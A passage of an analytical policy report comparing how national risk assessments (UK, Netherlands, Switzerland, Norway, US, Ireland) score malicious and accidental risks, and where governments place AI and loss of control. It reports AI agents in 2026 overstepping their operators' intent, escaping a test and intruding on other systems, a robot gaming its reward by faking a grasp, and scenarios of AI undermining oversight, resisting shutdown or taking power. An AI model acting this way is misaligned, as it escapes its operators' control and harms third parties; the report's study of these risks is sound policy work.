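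These rules also give a lower score to a competent attacker who leaves no trace. A scenario with no indications can start no higher than C, however easy it is to imagine, and can reach D only if the target is weak. The guidelines treat a plot that nobody has noticed the same as no plot, though intelligence services may have good reason to give more weight to plots they can see.

For both kinds of scenario, analysts draw an event tree if they can, which is a diagram that breaks an accident or an attack into successive steps. They can then judge the likelihood of each step or of the whole scenario, and they record a lower and an upper bound along with the expected class. They score a cluster of similar scenarios of comparable severity instead of one exact story, because a more detailed story would always look less likely. For a murder, for example, the guidelines say analysts should estimate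 the chance that a group with similar characteristics to the one in the scenario will kill some well-known Dutch person, rather than the chance that a particular group will kill a particular celebrity in a particular place.

ANV also has a rule for slow-moving dangers that are already present and may get worse. Analysts decide whether the danger is mainly malicious or mainly non-malicious and follow the corresponding procedure. Extreme heat and drought count as non-malicious, while the abuse of scarce raw materials by the countries that produce them counts as malicious. The rule lets analysts classify mixed cases, but they must judge which cause matters more. ANV has made little use of it, because the 2022 assessment described these dangers in words without scoring them.

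#### When motive changes the impact

Intent plays no formal part in the UK's impact score, but in the Netherlands it affects one of eighteen measures, loss of control over the country's digital space. Analysts score this measure whenever someone gains unwanted access to important networks, whatever they then do with that access. Because a technical fault or human error can also open up a network, ANV raises the score by one class if the intruder had an ideological or political aim.

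If a faulty update accidentally let outsiders into the systems of several Dutch electricity companies, the incident might score C on this measure. If a foreign state broke into the same systems for political reasons, the incident would score D, even if the state had done nothing yet. The higher score makes sense because a hostile state may be preparing to cut the power, but analysts cannot finish scoring the impact of an intrusion until they know who was behind it. They can score most other measures without knowing this. The measure for loss of territory, for example, uses the same table of area and duration for a flooded region as for one that an enemy has occupied.

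ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023) presents its results by theme, with separate chapters on major accidents, terrorism, cyber threats and threats to critical infrastructure. An attack on a power company could belong in any of the last three. As early as 2010, the Dutch government plotted the results of its assessment on a single diagram. That year's edition added a cyber conflict, a rail accident and the failure of an internet exchange. The government still treats the 2022 assessment as part of the framework for all departments.

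### Norway: can analysts avoid probability?

Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB) has published scenario analyses since 2011. According to DSB's *Analyser av krisescenarioer 2019*, they cover natural events, major accidents and deliberate acts in one collection, and have a longer time horizon than the annual assessments from three other Norwegian agencies. Those annual assessments also cover deliberate acts.

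Norway also has two competing national standards for assessing risk. NS 5814 defines risk by probability and consequence, as in most engineering. NS 5832, which is for deliberate acts, bases the assessment on the value of what needs protecting, the threat to it and its vulnerability, and doesn't require the analyst to state how likely an attack is.

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) compared approaches based on the two standards and found that the first had a clearer and much broader scientific basis. It also concluded that analysts of deliberate acts cannot avoid judging probability, even if they use the second standard and find the judgement difficult.

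FFI's conclusion also challenges the Swiss method. Suppose guards for a substation would cost a ministry CHF 5 million a year and would certainly prevent an attack that would do CHF 1 billion of damage. The guards are worth their cost only if the chance of an attack is above 0.5% a year. A ministry that pays for them is acting as if the chance is at least that high, even if no one has written down a number.

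The Swiss could reply that many decisions need only a ranking. If one attack is both more plausible and more damaging than another, it should come first whatever the exact probabilities. But a ranking is not enough when the more plausible attack is the less damaging one, or when the ministry has to choose between guarding a substation and raising a flood wall. FFI is right that these decisions, which are common in national planning, need a probability. A range such as 0.1–2% a year would often do, and would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

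FFI also suggested bow-tie diagrams, which show an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. FFI recommended them for deliberate acts, but the left side can also include accidents. A diagram of a regional power cut would show a storm, a faulty component and a hacker together as possible causes, while a register with separate entries would not.

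### A power failure in three systems

Suppose a region of a million people loses electricity for three days. The cause could be an accident, which engineers expect about once in a hundred years, or a cyber attack. Assume that the attack is conceivable, that nobody has found concrete signs of a plan, and that British assessors put its chance at 2% over two years. At a constant rate, this is also about 1% a year. Swiss experts give the attack a 3 for intent and a 2 for feasibility. The likelihoods would look like this:

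| | UK | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 4.9% in five years: score 3 | 4.9% in five years: class C | once in 100 years |
| Cyber attack | 2% in two years: score 3 | class C, or B or D depending on the grid's defences | plausibility 2.5, "somewhat plausible" |
| Same diagram? | yes | the classes allow it | no |

A British reader would see that the two are about equally likely, which in this case is correct. A Dutch reader might see the same. But if the analyst thought the grid was well defended, they would have put the attack one class lower, which for an accident means a chance of 0.05–0.5%. A Swiss reader could not tell which was more likely.

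The Swiss method shows more clearly that the outage does the same harm whether a storm or a hacker causes it. Electricity is in FOCP's second group of goods and services, which has a tenth of the weight of essentials such as drinking water and emergency calls. Three million person-days without power, at CHF 500 each and a weight of 0.1, add CHF 150 million to the damage. If the pumps also failed and cut off the water, that would add another CHF 1.5 billion. Neither sum depends on the cause. Dutch analysts would also give both causes the same score for disruption to daily life, but only the hacker would add to the score for digital space.

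The actual scenarios differ more than those in this example. The UK's power outage entry covers the loss of the whole national grid. FOCP describes a major electricity shortage in which supply falls by 30%, the government rations power for twelve weeks and there are no uncontrolled outages. Rationing requires quotas and legal powers, while recovery from a blackout requires a way to restart power stations. Comparing the two countries' scores without reading the scenarios would therefore be misleading, even if both used the same scale.

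### Assessments that leave attacks out

The European Commission's *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010) encourage member states to assess natural and man-made disasters together, but exclude armed conflict, terrorism and other malicious threats. A government that followed them closely would assess the accidental release of a chemical but not a deliberate one.

European law makes a different distinction. The 2013 decision on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries send each other help in disasters, covers preparedness for and response to the consequences of terrorism, but not prevention. The same limit applies to radiological disasters, including accidents, so it does not depend only on malice. For terrorism, the limit probably reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Rescue teams can help another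 country after an explosion whatever caused it, but preventing a bombing requires intelligence that governments are reluctant to share.

*National Risk Assessments: A Cross Country Perspective* (2018), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares practice in twenty member countries and treats hazards and threats as parts of one national assessment. It follows a 2014 OECD recommendation, which includes terrorist attacks, earthquakes and industrial accidents in its definition of critical risks. The recommendation does not require countries to measure them all in the same way.

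Some countries include attacks in their planning but publish much less about them. Canada's 2012 federal guidelines for all-hazards assessment cover malicious threats, but its first public *National Risk Profile* (2023) focuses on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. New Zealand lists malicious threats as one of five groups of national risks, alongside natural, biological and technological hazards and economic crises, but does not publish a scored matrix like the UK's. In the 2010s, Germany's federal government reported to parliament on scenarios including river floods, a pandemic, a storm surge and a drought.

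An assessment that leaves out attacks is easier to publish and check, because most of its evidence is public. But it understates the value of preparations that help with both attacks and other risks. Some generators, for example, are worth buying only if officials count sabotage as well as storms.

### Choosing a design

The Dutch five-year period and the Swiss damage scale both improve on the UK's method, and each could be used without the rest of its system. The UK could assess malicious and non-malicious risks over the same period and still use percentages. The Swiss could keep their two diagrams and add a wide range of annual frequencies for attacks, to be used only for decisions that require it.

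| Design | Example | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale and one unit of time | US Strategic National Risk Assessment | Officials can compare attacks with accidents and add their frequencies together | The figures for attacks may be little better than guesses |
| One scale, two time windows | UK | Forecasts of attacks stay short, and everything fits on one matrix | The same score means different yearly rates |
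| One set of classes, two tests | Netherlands | All risks share a five-year period and can share a diagram | A class has a percentage for accidents but only a description for attacks |
| Two diagrams with a shared damage scale | Switzerland | Nobody has to invent a frequency for attacks, and damage stays comparable | Officials cannot calculate an expected loss from attacks or a combined likelihood |
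| Attacks left out | European Commission guidelines of 2010 | The evidence is mostly public and testable | Shared preparations look less valuable, and a failure of unknown cause may fall outside the assessment |

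## Where have the UK's risk assessments placed AI?

The UK government has classed AI as a chronic risk since 2023. It scores only acute risks for likelihood and impact, so chronic risks do not appear on its risk matrix. The government also describes AI as a tool that makes attacks easier. Ministers say that loss of control over AI is in a separate register of AI risks, which the government has not published.

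### The 2023 register

The foreword to the UK's 2023 register mentions AI as a technology that brings opportunities and risks. The section on chronic risks discusses AI alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. It describes the implications of AI as "spanning chronic and acute risks" and gives two examples: AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and mishandling the technology could make the economy less competitive.

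Neither example would obviously need an emergency response, so the section allows for acute harm from AI but does not describe any. Much of the rest is about the government's plans. The UK was to host the first global summit on AI safety, and a white paper in March 2023 had promised a central function to identify and monitor risks from AI.

At the summit that November, the UK and other countries signed the Bletchley declaration. The declaration, quoted in a later House of Lords Library briefing, says substantial risks may come from intentional misuse of AI or from "unintended issues of control". This is close to the register's distinction between malicious and non-malicious risks. The briefing also cites an October 2023 report in which the Government Office for Science discussed AI systems that might undermine human control. By the end of 2023, the government had recognised loss of control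 as a possible danger, though not in its register.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government's July 2025 analysis of 26 chronic risks has a four-page entry on the "use and capability" of AI. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which developed the method together, thought the usual estimates of probability and impact would work less well for such widespread and lasting problems. They relied on published research, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how risks affect one another, so the entry gives planners no figure to compare with the scores for a flood or a cyber attack.

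The entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. It includes:

- crimes and attacks that people might commit with AI, such as fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons
- faults in what AI systems produce, such as unfair decisions that result from biased training data
- effects on the economy and society, such as job losses, lower tax revenue, greater inequality and higher energy use

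The entry does not discuss loss of control. It comes closest when it mentions, without elaborating, that advances in AI may outpace safety measures. It also includes some unintended harms, such as biased decisions, but these are different from loss of control. A biased recruitment system is still doing the job its operator gave it, and the operator can switch it off.

The government also focuses on misuse in its predictions. It expects that easier access to AI could help less sophisticated malicious actors in the short term. It worries that, in the longer term, an arms race between countries would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

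A diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and the dominance of a few technology companies. The other two, a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, are acute, and both involve a person using AI to do harm.

The method also allows links to accidents. The analysis connects reliance on digital platforms with a technological failure in critical financial market infrastructure, which is a non-malicious risk. The diagrams show only examples, so the absence of an accident from the AI diagram does not mean officials thought one impossible.

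The choice of examples still matters because the owner of each acute risk has to show how chronic risks make it worse. The AI entry can show the owner of a cyber attack risk how AI might help the attacker, but it gives the owner of accidental disruption to data infrastructure no example of an AI system causing the disruption by itself.

Officials may have left out loss of control because the analysis is about continuing problems and loss of control would be an event, although the entry does include another event, an attack with a biological weapon, as a possible result of AI. Or they may have been dealing with loss of control elsewhere. In the same month, RAND Europe published a government-commissioned report on how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND Europe recommended that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of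 control and on criteria for detecting it.

The entry may not change for some time. The government describes the current analysis as a snapshot that it will not necessarily keep up to date, and it plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

### The MI5 speech and the House of Lords

Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, raised loss of control in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. MI5 mostly deals with people who intend harm, such as terrorists and foreign spies. McCallum said the agency also needed to consider possible future risks from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control".

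He called himself a technology optimist and said he was not predicting the plot of a Hollywood film. AI might never "mean" us harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The passage quoted by the House of Lords Library gives no likelihood or timescale, but it shows that the head of an agency concerned with malicious threats saw a possible role for his agency in dealing with a risk that might involve no malice.

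Three weeks later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra responded for the government to a written question about whether it had assessed the potential impact of superintelligent AI on national security. Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that could outperform humans at all cognitive tasks. She replied that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems, was building an evidence base, but she did not say whether the government had made an assessment. She listed loss of control among the risks AISI studies, along with chemical and biological weapons and crimes such as fraud.

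Lord Fairfax of Cameron used McCallum's warning as the basis for a short debate in the House of Lords, scheduled for 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library briefing for the debate describes two ways of losing control. In the passive form, people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned.

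The passive form could develop over years, like the problems in the Chronic Risks Analysis, while the active form could happen suddenly enough to need an emergency response. According to the briefing, experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. The experts disagreed about whether and when the active form would become a significant risk.

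The Lords discussed superintelligent AI again on 26 January, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The government said that AISI's findings would inform the regulators responsible for AI. A peer then quoted McCallum and a warning from AISI that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The government's answer addressed preventing harm through regulation but did not explain who would respond if prevention failed.

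### The AI risk register

The clearest public statement about loss of control and the national register came on 25 February 2026, in Jarvis's reply to Iqbal Mohamed MP's question to the Cabinet Office about the next edition. As well as calling AI a chronic risk, Jarvis said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register. He said it covered the "full spectrum" of AI risks to the UK, including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and that it included loss-of-control scenarios. He neither committed to adding those scenarios to the national register nor ruled it out.

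The Chronic Risks Analysis, which he recommended as the place where the government deals with AI, does not cover loss of control in its AI entry. The AI risk register includes loss of control, but outsiders cannot read it.

DSIT's Central AI Risk Function keeps the AI risk register. The department set up this team in autumn 2023, a few months after the white paper promised one. According to the House of Lords Library, the team works with AISI to coordinate efforts to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. AISI does the technical work. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people check behaviour that a monitoring system has flagged. Another funds research on making AI systems do what people intend.

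The government has not released the AI risk register's scenarios, its method or any scores it may contain. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the register divides risks into malicious and non-malicious, what period it covers, or who would have to act on a loss-of-control scenario.

The register contains such scenarios, so officials must have been able to describe a loss of control in at least some detail. The scenarios may still not be ready for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which may require more detail and evidence. A lower standard would be reasonable for a list meant to cover every AI risk.

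On 5 March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered several more questions on the subject. One was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations for loss of control across government. He replied that AISI was studying the abilities that might help AI evade control, and that its Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for research. He did not name any mechanism for coordinating departments in an emergency or mention the Central AI Risk Function, whose job is coordination.

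Another question was how DSIT defined loss of control, and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan began his answer with the same general statement that AI models might behave in unintended ways. Without a shared definition, departments could reach very different estimates of how often loss of control happens. Suppose ten AI agents get out of their test environments in a year, and operators stop nine of them within an hour but need a week to stop the tenth. A department that counts every escape would record ten losses of control, while one that counts only systems that are hard to stop would record one.

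Asked a broader question about the risks of advanced AI, Narayan said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. He mentioned autonomous AI among AISI's concerns and pointed to the National Security Strategy. Later that month, an MP asked how AISI would systematically learn of incidents with autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan began his reply by describing AISI's work with leading AI developers. Developers know their own models well, but a water company or power station might be the first to notice an incident on its network.

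### The 2026 register

Defence Online (2026) named several of the new risks in the July 2026 register, and the UK government's guide to the register describes seven additions. None of the risks listed in either source is an AI risk.

The guide again uses AI as an example of a chronic risk. It says the government monitors how AI affects risks already in the register, such as cyber attacks, which AI can automate and make faster and easier for less skilled people to carry out. When Darren Jones, a senior minister, introduced the register to Parliament, he said that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The guide does not mention loss of control.

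If a risk assessment treats AI as something that makes attacks more likely, AI's effect may not show up in the scores. If AI doubled the chance of a cyber attack from 8% to 16% over two years, the attack would stay in the 5–25% band and still score 4, so the matrix would look the same.

The guide also puts three of the new entries under the heading "technology and AI": digital resilience failure, disruption to data infrastructure, and a cyber attack on data infrastructure. It cites the country's reliance on vulnerable systems and the CrowdStrike outage as reasons for including them. It does not mention that an AI agent could in principle cause a similar outage.

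Eight days after the register came out, the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT. According to the UK Government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office, which also runs the NSRA. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Central AI Risk Function or its register, so it is unclear who keeps the register now. If it also went to the Cabinet Office, one department would be responsible for both the AI risk register and the NSRA, which might make it easier to move a scenario from one to the other.

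### After the incidents of summer 2026

Ministers began to talk more urgently about loss of control after a series of incidents that summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, described cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. AI agents were carrying out tasks set by people but took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". In each case the agent had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement, and had decided for itself how to do the task. These cases differ from the misuse in the Chronic Risks Analysis because the people who set the tasks did not want the harmful actions.

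Narayan also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If the trend continued, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years, the period used for malicious risks, and about 4,000-fold in five years, the period used for non-malicious risks. The five-year figure is not reliable, and longer tasks do not make an accident more likely in the same proportion. But an assessor who scored an AI risk over five years would be guessing about systems very different from today's.

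On 12 October the government announced new protections in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the minister also discussed in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, the protections include work to prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. This is closer to emergency planning than the research ministers described in March. The government is also considering a system for reporting near misses (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). Such reports could eventually give assessors some of the evidence they would need to estimate a likelihood.

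In the speech, Narayan described how an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data. He then said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's cyber defences would be breached. On the intelligence community's yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, which would score 5 in the register, while cyber attacks on infrastructure score 4. The two do not necessarily conflict, because the minister was talking about any breach, with no time limit, while the register scores only a severe attack within two years.

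The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street, 2026) summarises his message as a call for humans always to keep control of AI. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, he also wants an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

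The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that, according to Burnham, AISI thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but is not certain of this. At the same hearing, he said that attackers had used AI tools in a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline. The authorities did not yet know who was responsible. The register already treats AI as a tool for attackers, which covers an attack like this but not the loss of control that Burnham warned about.

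### What is public and what is not

Four government assessments could include loss of control, and outsiders can read only two of them:

| Assessment | Status | How it treats AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register (2026) | Published | A chronic risk that also makes cyber attacks easier, according to the guide | Not among the additions the government has described |
| Chronic Risks Analysis (2025) | Published | One of 26 chronic risks, with links to cyber and CBRN attacks | Not in the AI entry |
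| AI risk register | Unpublished | Covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks | Included, according to Jarvis, but the details are unknown |
| National Security Risk Assessment | Classified | Unknown, apart from what the government publishes | Unknown |

The NSRA is the hardest to judge because it is classified. The public register has the same structure but omits some sensitive details, so the NSRA could include a loss-of-control scenario that the public register doesn't. When an MP asked Jarvis about such scenarios, he mentioned only the AI risk register, which may suggest that the NSRA had none in February 2026. But he might not have been free to say if it had, and officials can now add a risk at any time.

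## Where have other governments placed AI?

Like the UK, other governments have mostly treated AI as a technology that makes existing dangers worse. The United States went further in 2024, when an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, and discussed whether people could lose control of AI. Ireland lists AI as a strategic risk, and the Dutch intelligence services have analysed how it affects threats to national security.

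### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It requires DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The Act's examples, now in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the United States Code, include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes to the climate. None of the examples names AI. The closest is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

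That phrase puts deliberate and accidental harm in a single category. The Act also uses "threats" for everything on its list, asteroids included.

DHS must give Congress expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It has to estimate these for individual threats only where doing so is "reasonably feasible and credible". It must also list very unlikely threats, which the UK's reasonable worst-case scenarios exclude.

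DHS and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for DHS. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews the published research on six threats and hazards. Henry Willis had also led RAND's 2018 project for DHS, which left AI off its list of 28. The 2024 report uses AI and synthetic biology to represent emerging technologies, and discusses synthetic biology under pandemics.

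### A risk without a likelihood

Willis and colleagues give no likelihood for a catastrophe involving AI. Their findings for the six risks are:

| Risk | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 300 m across | about once in 100,000 years | geological records and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcano | about once in 15,000 years | clear evidence of past eruptions, but gaps in the record |
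| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | good near-term forecasts, with more doubt about later decades |
| Nuclear war | from negligible to over 80% this century | direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | no single figure, but natural pandemics will become more common | strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
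| AI | "deeply uncertain" | little data and little rigorous modelling |

The volcano figure equals a 0.2% chance over 30 years, the period Congress asked about. The range for nuclear war is too wide to help a planner much, but it shows how far experts disagree.

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, what probabilities to give them, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI is especially difficult to assess because most of its effects come through other dangers. For example, analysts cannot calculate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war if they have no credible probability for such a war.

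Some researchers have instead asked experts to estimate the risk. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. An identical survey in 2016 had the same result, while a similar one in 2019 produced 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them experts in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, more than 20 times the chance of a supereruption over the same period.

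But the survey figures measure opinion, and Willis and colleagues present them as a reason for more research. The figures would also be hard to use in a register because the 2022 question had no time limit and did not distinguish between harm from an attacker, a fault or a system that nobody could control.

### Attack and failure in one entry

Unlike an asteroid or a volcano, AI has no physical effect of its own, so Willis and colleagues compare it to petrol poured on a fire. They describe two ways it could make a catastrophe more likely. People who want to cause one could use AI to help them, which in UK terms is a malicious risk, or AI could influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals, which is a non-malicious risk.

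Their detailed list of causes is harder to divide into malicious and non-malicious. It includes robustness failures, in which unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. Researchers have made a car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign, and a vandal could do the same. But a system can also fail because its surroundings differ from its training data, so the car might miss a stop sign that nobody has tampered with.

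The causes also include specification failures, in which a system pursues a goal that does not match what people want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. Although nobody intended it and no part was broken, the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

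The nuclear scenarios show that one event can combine the two kinds of cause. In the simplest scenario, a badly designed AI system sets off a weapon that no human meant to use. Willis and colleagues think this is the least likely. They think it much more likely that a system would wrongly report an incoming strike and a leader would order retaliation. The false report could come from a design fault or from an attacker tampering with the system, but in either case the leader would launch the weapons on purpose.

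The assessment keeps all these cases in one entry, so it doesn't have to classify them. But the entry is too broad for a single likelihood, because it covers both a terrorist group that uses AI to help make a weapon and a trading program that causes a market crash.

### AI outside human control

Willis and colleagues discuss an AI takeover under the heading "global human disempowerment". In this scenario, a superintelligent AI system takes power and resources to pursue its own goals, and people cannot understand or stop it.

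They say the likelihood of this over a period such as 100 years is unknowable, and they find no compelling evidence that it could happen in the next 30. They also say it is unclear what the system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, even if people did lose control. They describe such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

This is a fair description of the weakest part of the argument in 2024, but a lack of evidence does not show that loss of control is impossible. Some relevant evidence has appeared since. The AI agents that took actions their operators had not intended in 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, but they showed the kind of behaviour that loss-of-control scenarios depend on.

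RAND's conclusion also concerns a much larger event than a national register requires. One of its thresholds for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In the UK's register, an event that kills just over 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths. An AI system that shut down a region's water supply for a month and resisted attempts to remove it could be a serious national emergency without coming close to RAND's threshold.

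A smaller kind of loss of control appears elsewhere in the assessment, among ordinary AI errors. Willis and colleagues warn that an AI system that behaves adversarially may be hard to shut down. They compare it to the computer worms described in a 1989 paper, which hid themselves and replicated faster than people could delete them. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence and has a precedent, although people wrote the worms. It would probably be a better starting point for a register entry than a global takeover.

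By March 2026, other RAND researchers had named cyber attacks, misuse of biological weapons and "loss of human control" as catastrophic harms that cause growing concern (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). They surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising laws and policies for reducing these risks. Their study is not a government assessment, and listing the three harms together does not mean they are equally likely.

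### Prevention without a response

The assessment's advice on AI is nearly the reverse of its advice on supervolcanoes. Nobody knows a credible way to prevent an eruption, so most of its options are for coping with one, such as warnings, large-scale evacuations and untested ideas like catching the erupted material in stratospheric tents. To prevent an AI catastrophe, Willis and colleagues suggest that governments and developers could pause development until safety protocols exist, keep people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitor systems in use and make sure they can modify them or restore an earlier version. But the assessment lists no way to reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe once it has begun, and marks response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

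Emergency planners need not accept this, because planning that applies whatever the cause of a disaster would cover part of the response. The Act itself requires some planning of this kind. *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires DHS to write a strategy for helping civilians when disasters have disabled several kinds of infrastructure, left state and local governments largely unable to function, and exceeded the country's normal capacity to respond. The strategy must also assume that the armed forces cannot provide much help.

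Such a strategy would cover many of the needs after a loss of control, but planners would still need an AI scenario to work out how engineers could isolate a system that was still running.

### What happened to the mandate

DHS owed Congress its first report by 23 December 2023. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), the newsletter that announced the assessment, came out ten months later, on 31 October 2024. RAND's work was meant to inform the government's response and does not necessarily represent DHS's official view. It is unclear whether DHS has sent Congress its own report.

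The Act also requires DHS to add the strategy for civilians as an annex to each federal emergency plan. FEMA must then lead an exercise within a year, and DHS must report on it within another year. But the Act sets no date for the annexes, so if DHS never adds them, the exercise and the second report never come due. No annex or exercise under the Act appears to be public.

PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security*, a copy of the statute updated in April 2026, still includes the duty to assess these risks. The next report is due in December 2033, ten years after the first. That interval may suit asteroid risk, but an assessment of AI written in 2024 will be of little use by 2033.

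Congress explicitly included accidents with new technology in this mandate, unlike President Trump's 2025 order for a register of "natural and malign risks".

### Ireland: a technological risk

The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as a strategic risk to the country. It places the entry under technological risks, along with energy security, digital exclusion, cyber security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

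The Irish headings group risks by subject, with no separate group for malicious ones. Armed conflict and terrorism come under geopolitical risks, and chemical and biological threats come under technological risks. Officials could therefore add AI without deciding whether the main danger was an attacker, an accident or a slow change in society.

The previous edition dealt with all three kinds of risk, but its examples for AI were mainly social and political. According to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023), the government thought AI might spread conspiracies, reshape jobs and create political instability. Spreading conspiracies requires someone to misuse AI, but jobs could disappear even if everyone used it as intended. These risks are closer to the UK's chronic risks than to sudden emergencies.

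Ireland's list may now be out of date. The prime minister's department usually publishes it every year after a public consultation, but The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported in March that no edition had appeared since 2024. The government had not explained why. Roderic O'Gorman, an opposition politician, criticised the government for neglecting the assessment at a time of international crisis.

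### The Netherlands: stronger versions of existing threats

The main Dutch risk assessment is the 2022 one by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (ANV). Its Dutch version, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*, lists four topics that cut across its other themes. These are hybrid threats, climate change, the energy transition and tensions in society, so AI is not one of them.

Two years later the Netherlands published a separate analysis of AI and national security, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). The civilian and military intelligence services wrote it with the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

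According to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, the agencies' main conclusion was that AI very probably strengthens existing threats to the country, with both intended and unintended effects on its security. "Very probably" describes a general trend here, so it cannot be converted into the likelihood classes that ANV gives to particular events.

The agencies grouped the dangers by the part of national security each affects. Under territorial security they discuss AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models. Under economic security they discuss dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. This dependence can arise without an attack or an accident, so it would be hard to place in a register limited to those two categories, although a hostile government could later exploit it.

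### Categories in the three countries

The American, Irish and Dutch documents use different categories for AI:

| Country | Document | Year | Category for AI | Is loss of control mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 2022 | "emerging technologies", without naming AI | Not by name |
| United States | RAND's assessment for DHS | 2024 | One of six "threats and hazards", which mainly amplifies the others | Yes, as "global human disempowerment" |
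| Ireland | *National Risk Assessment* | 2024 | "Technological risks" | Unconfirmed |
| Netherlands | Intelligence services' analysis of AI | 2024 | Strengthens "existing threats" | Unconfirmed |

None of these categories depends on whether someone intends the harm. Like the UK, the American and Dutch documents treat AI largely as something that worsens other dangers. This approach suits loss of control less well than misuse, because with loss of control there may be no existing entry for AI to worsen.

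Three countries are too few to show what governments generally do, and all three are wealthy Western democracies. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the incidents of 2026 have changed any government's classification.

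## Could the AI agent incidents of 2026 be told apart from attacks?

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and got into another organisation's systems. The victim thought an attacker had sent them, and OpenAI took a week to connect the intrusion to its test. In two other cases, some or all of the victims did not notice the intrusion until an AI company told them.

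### Hugging Face, July 2026

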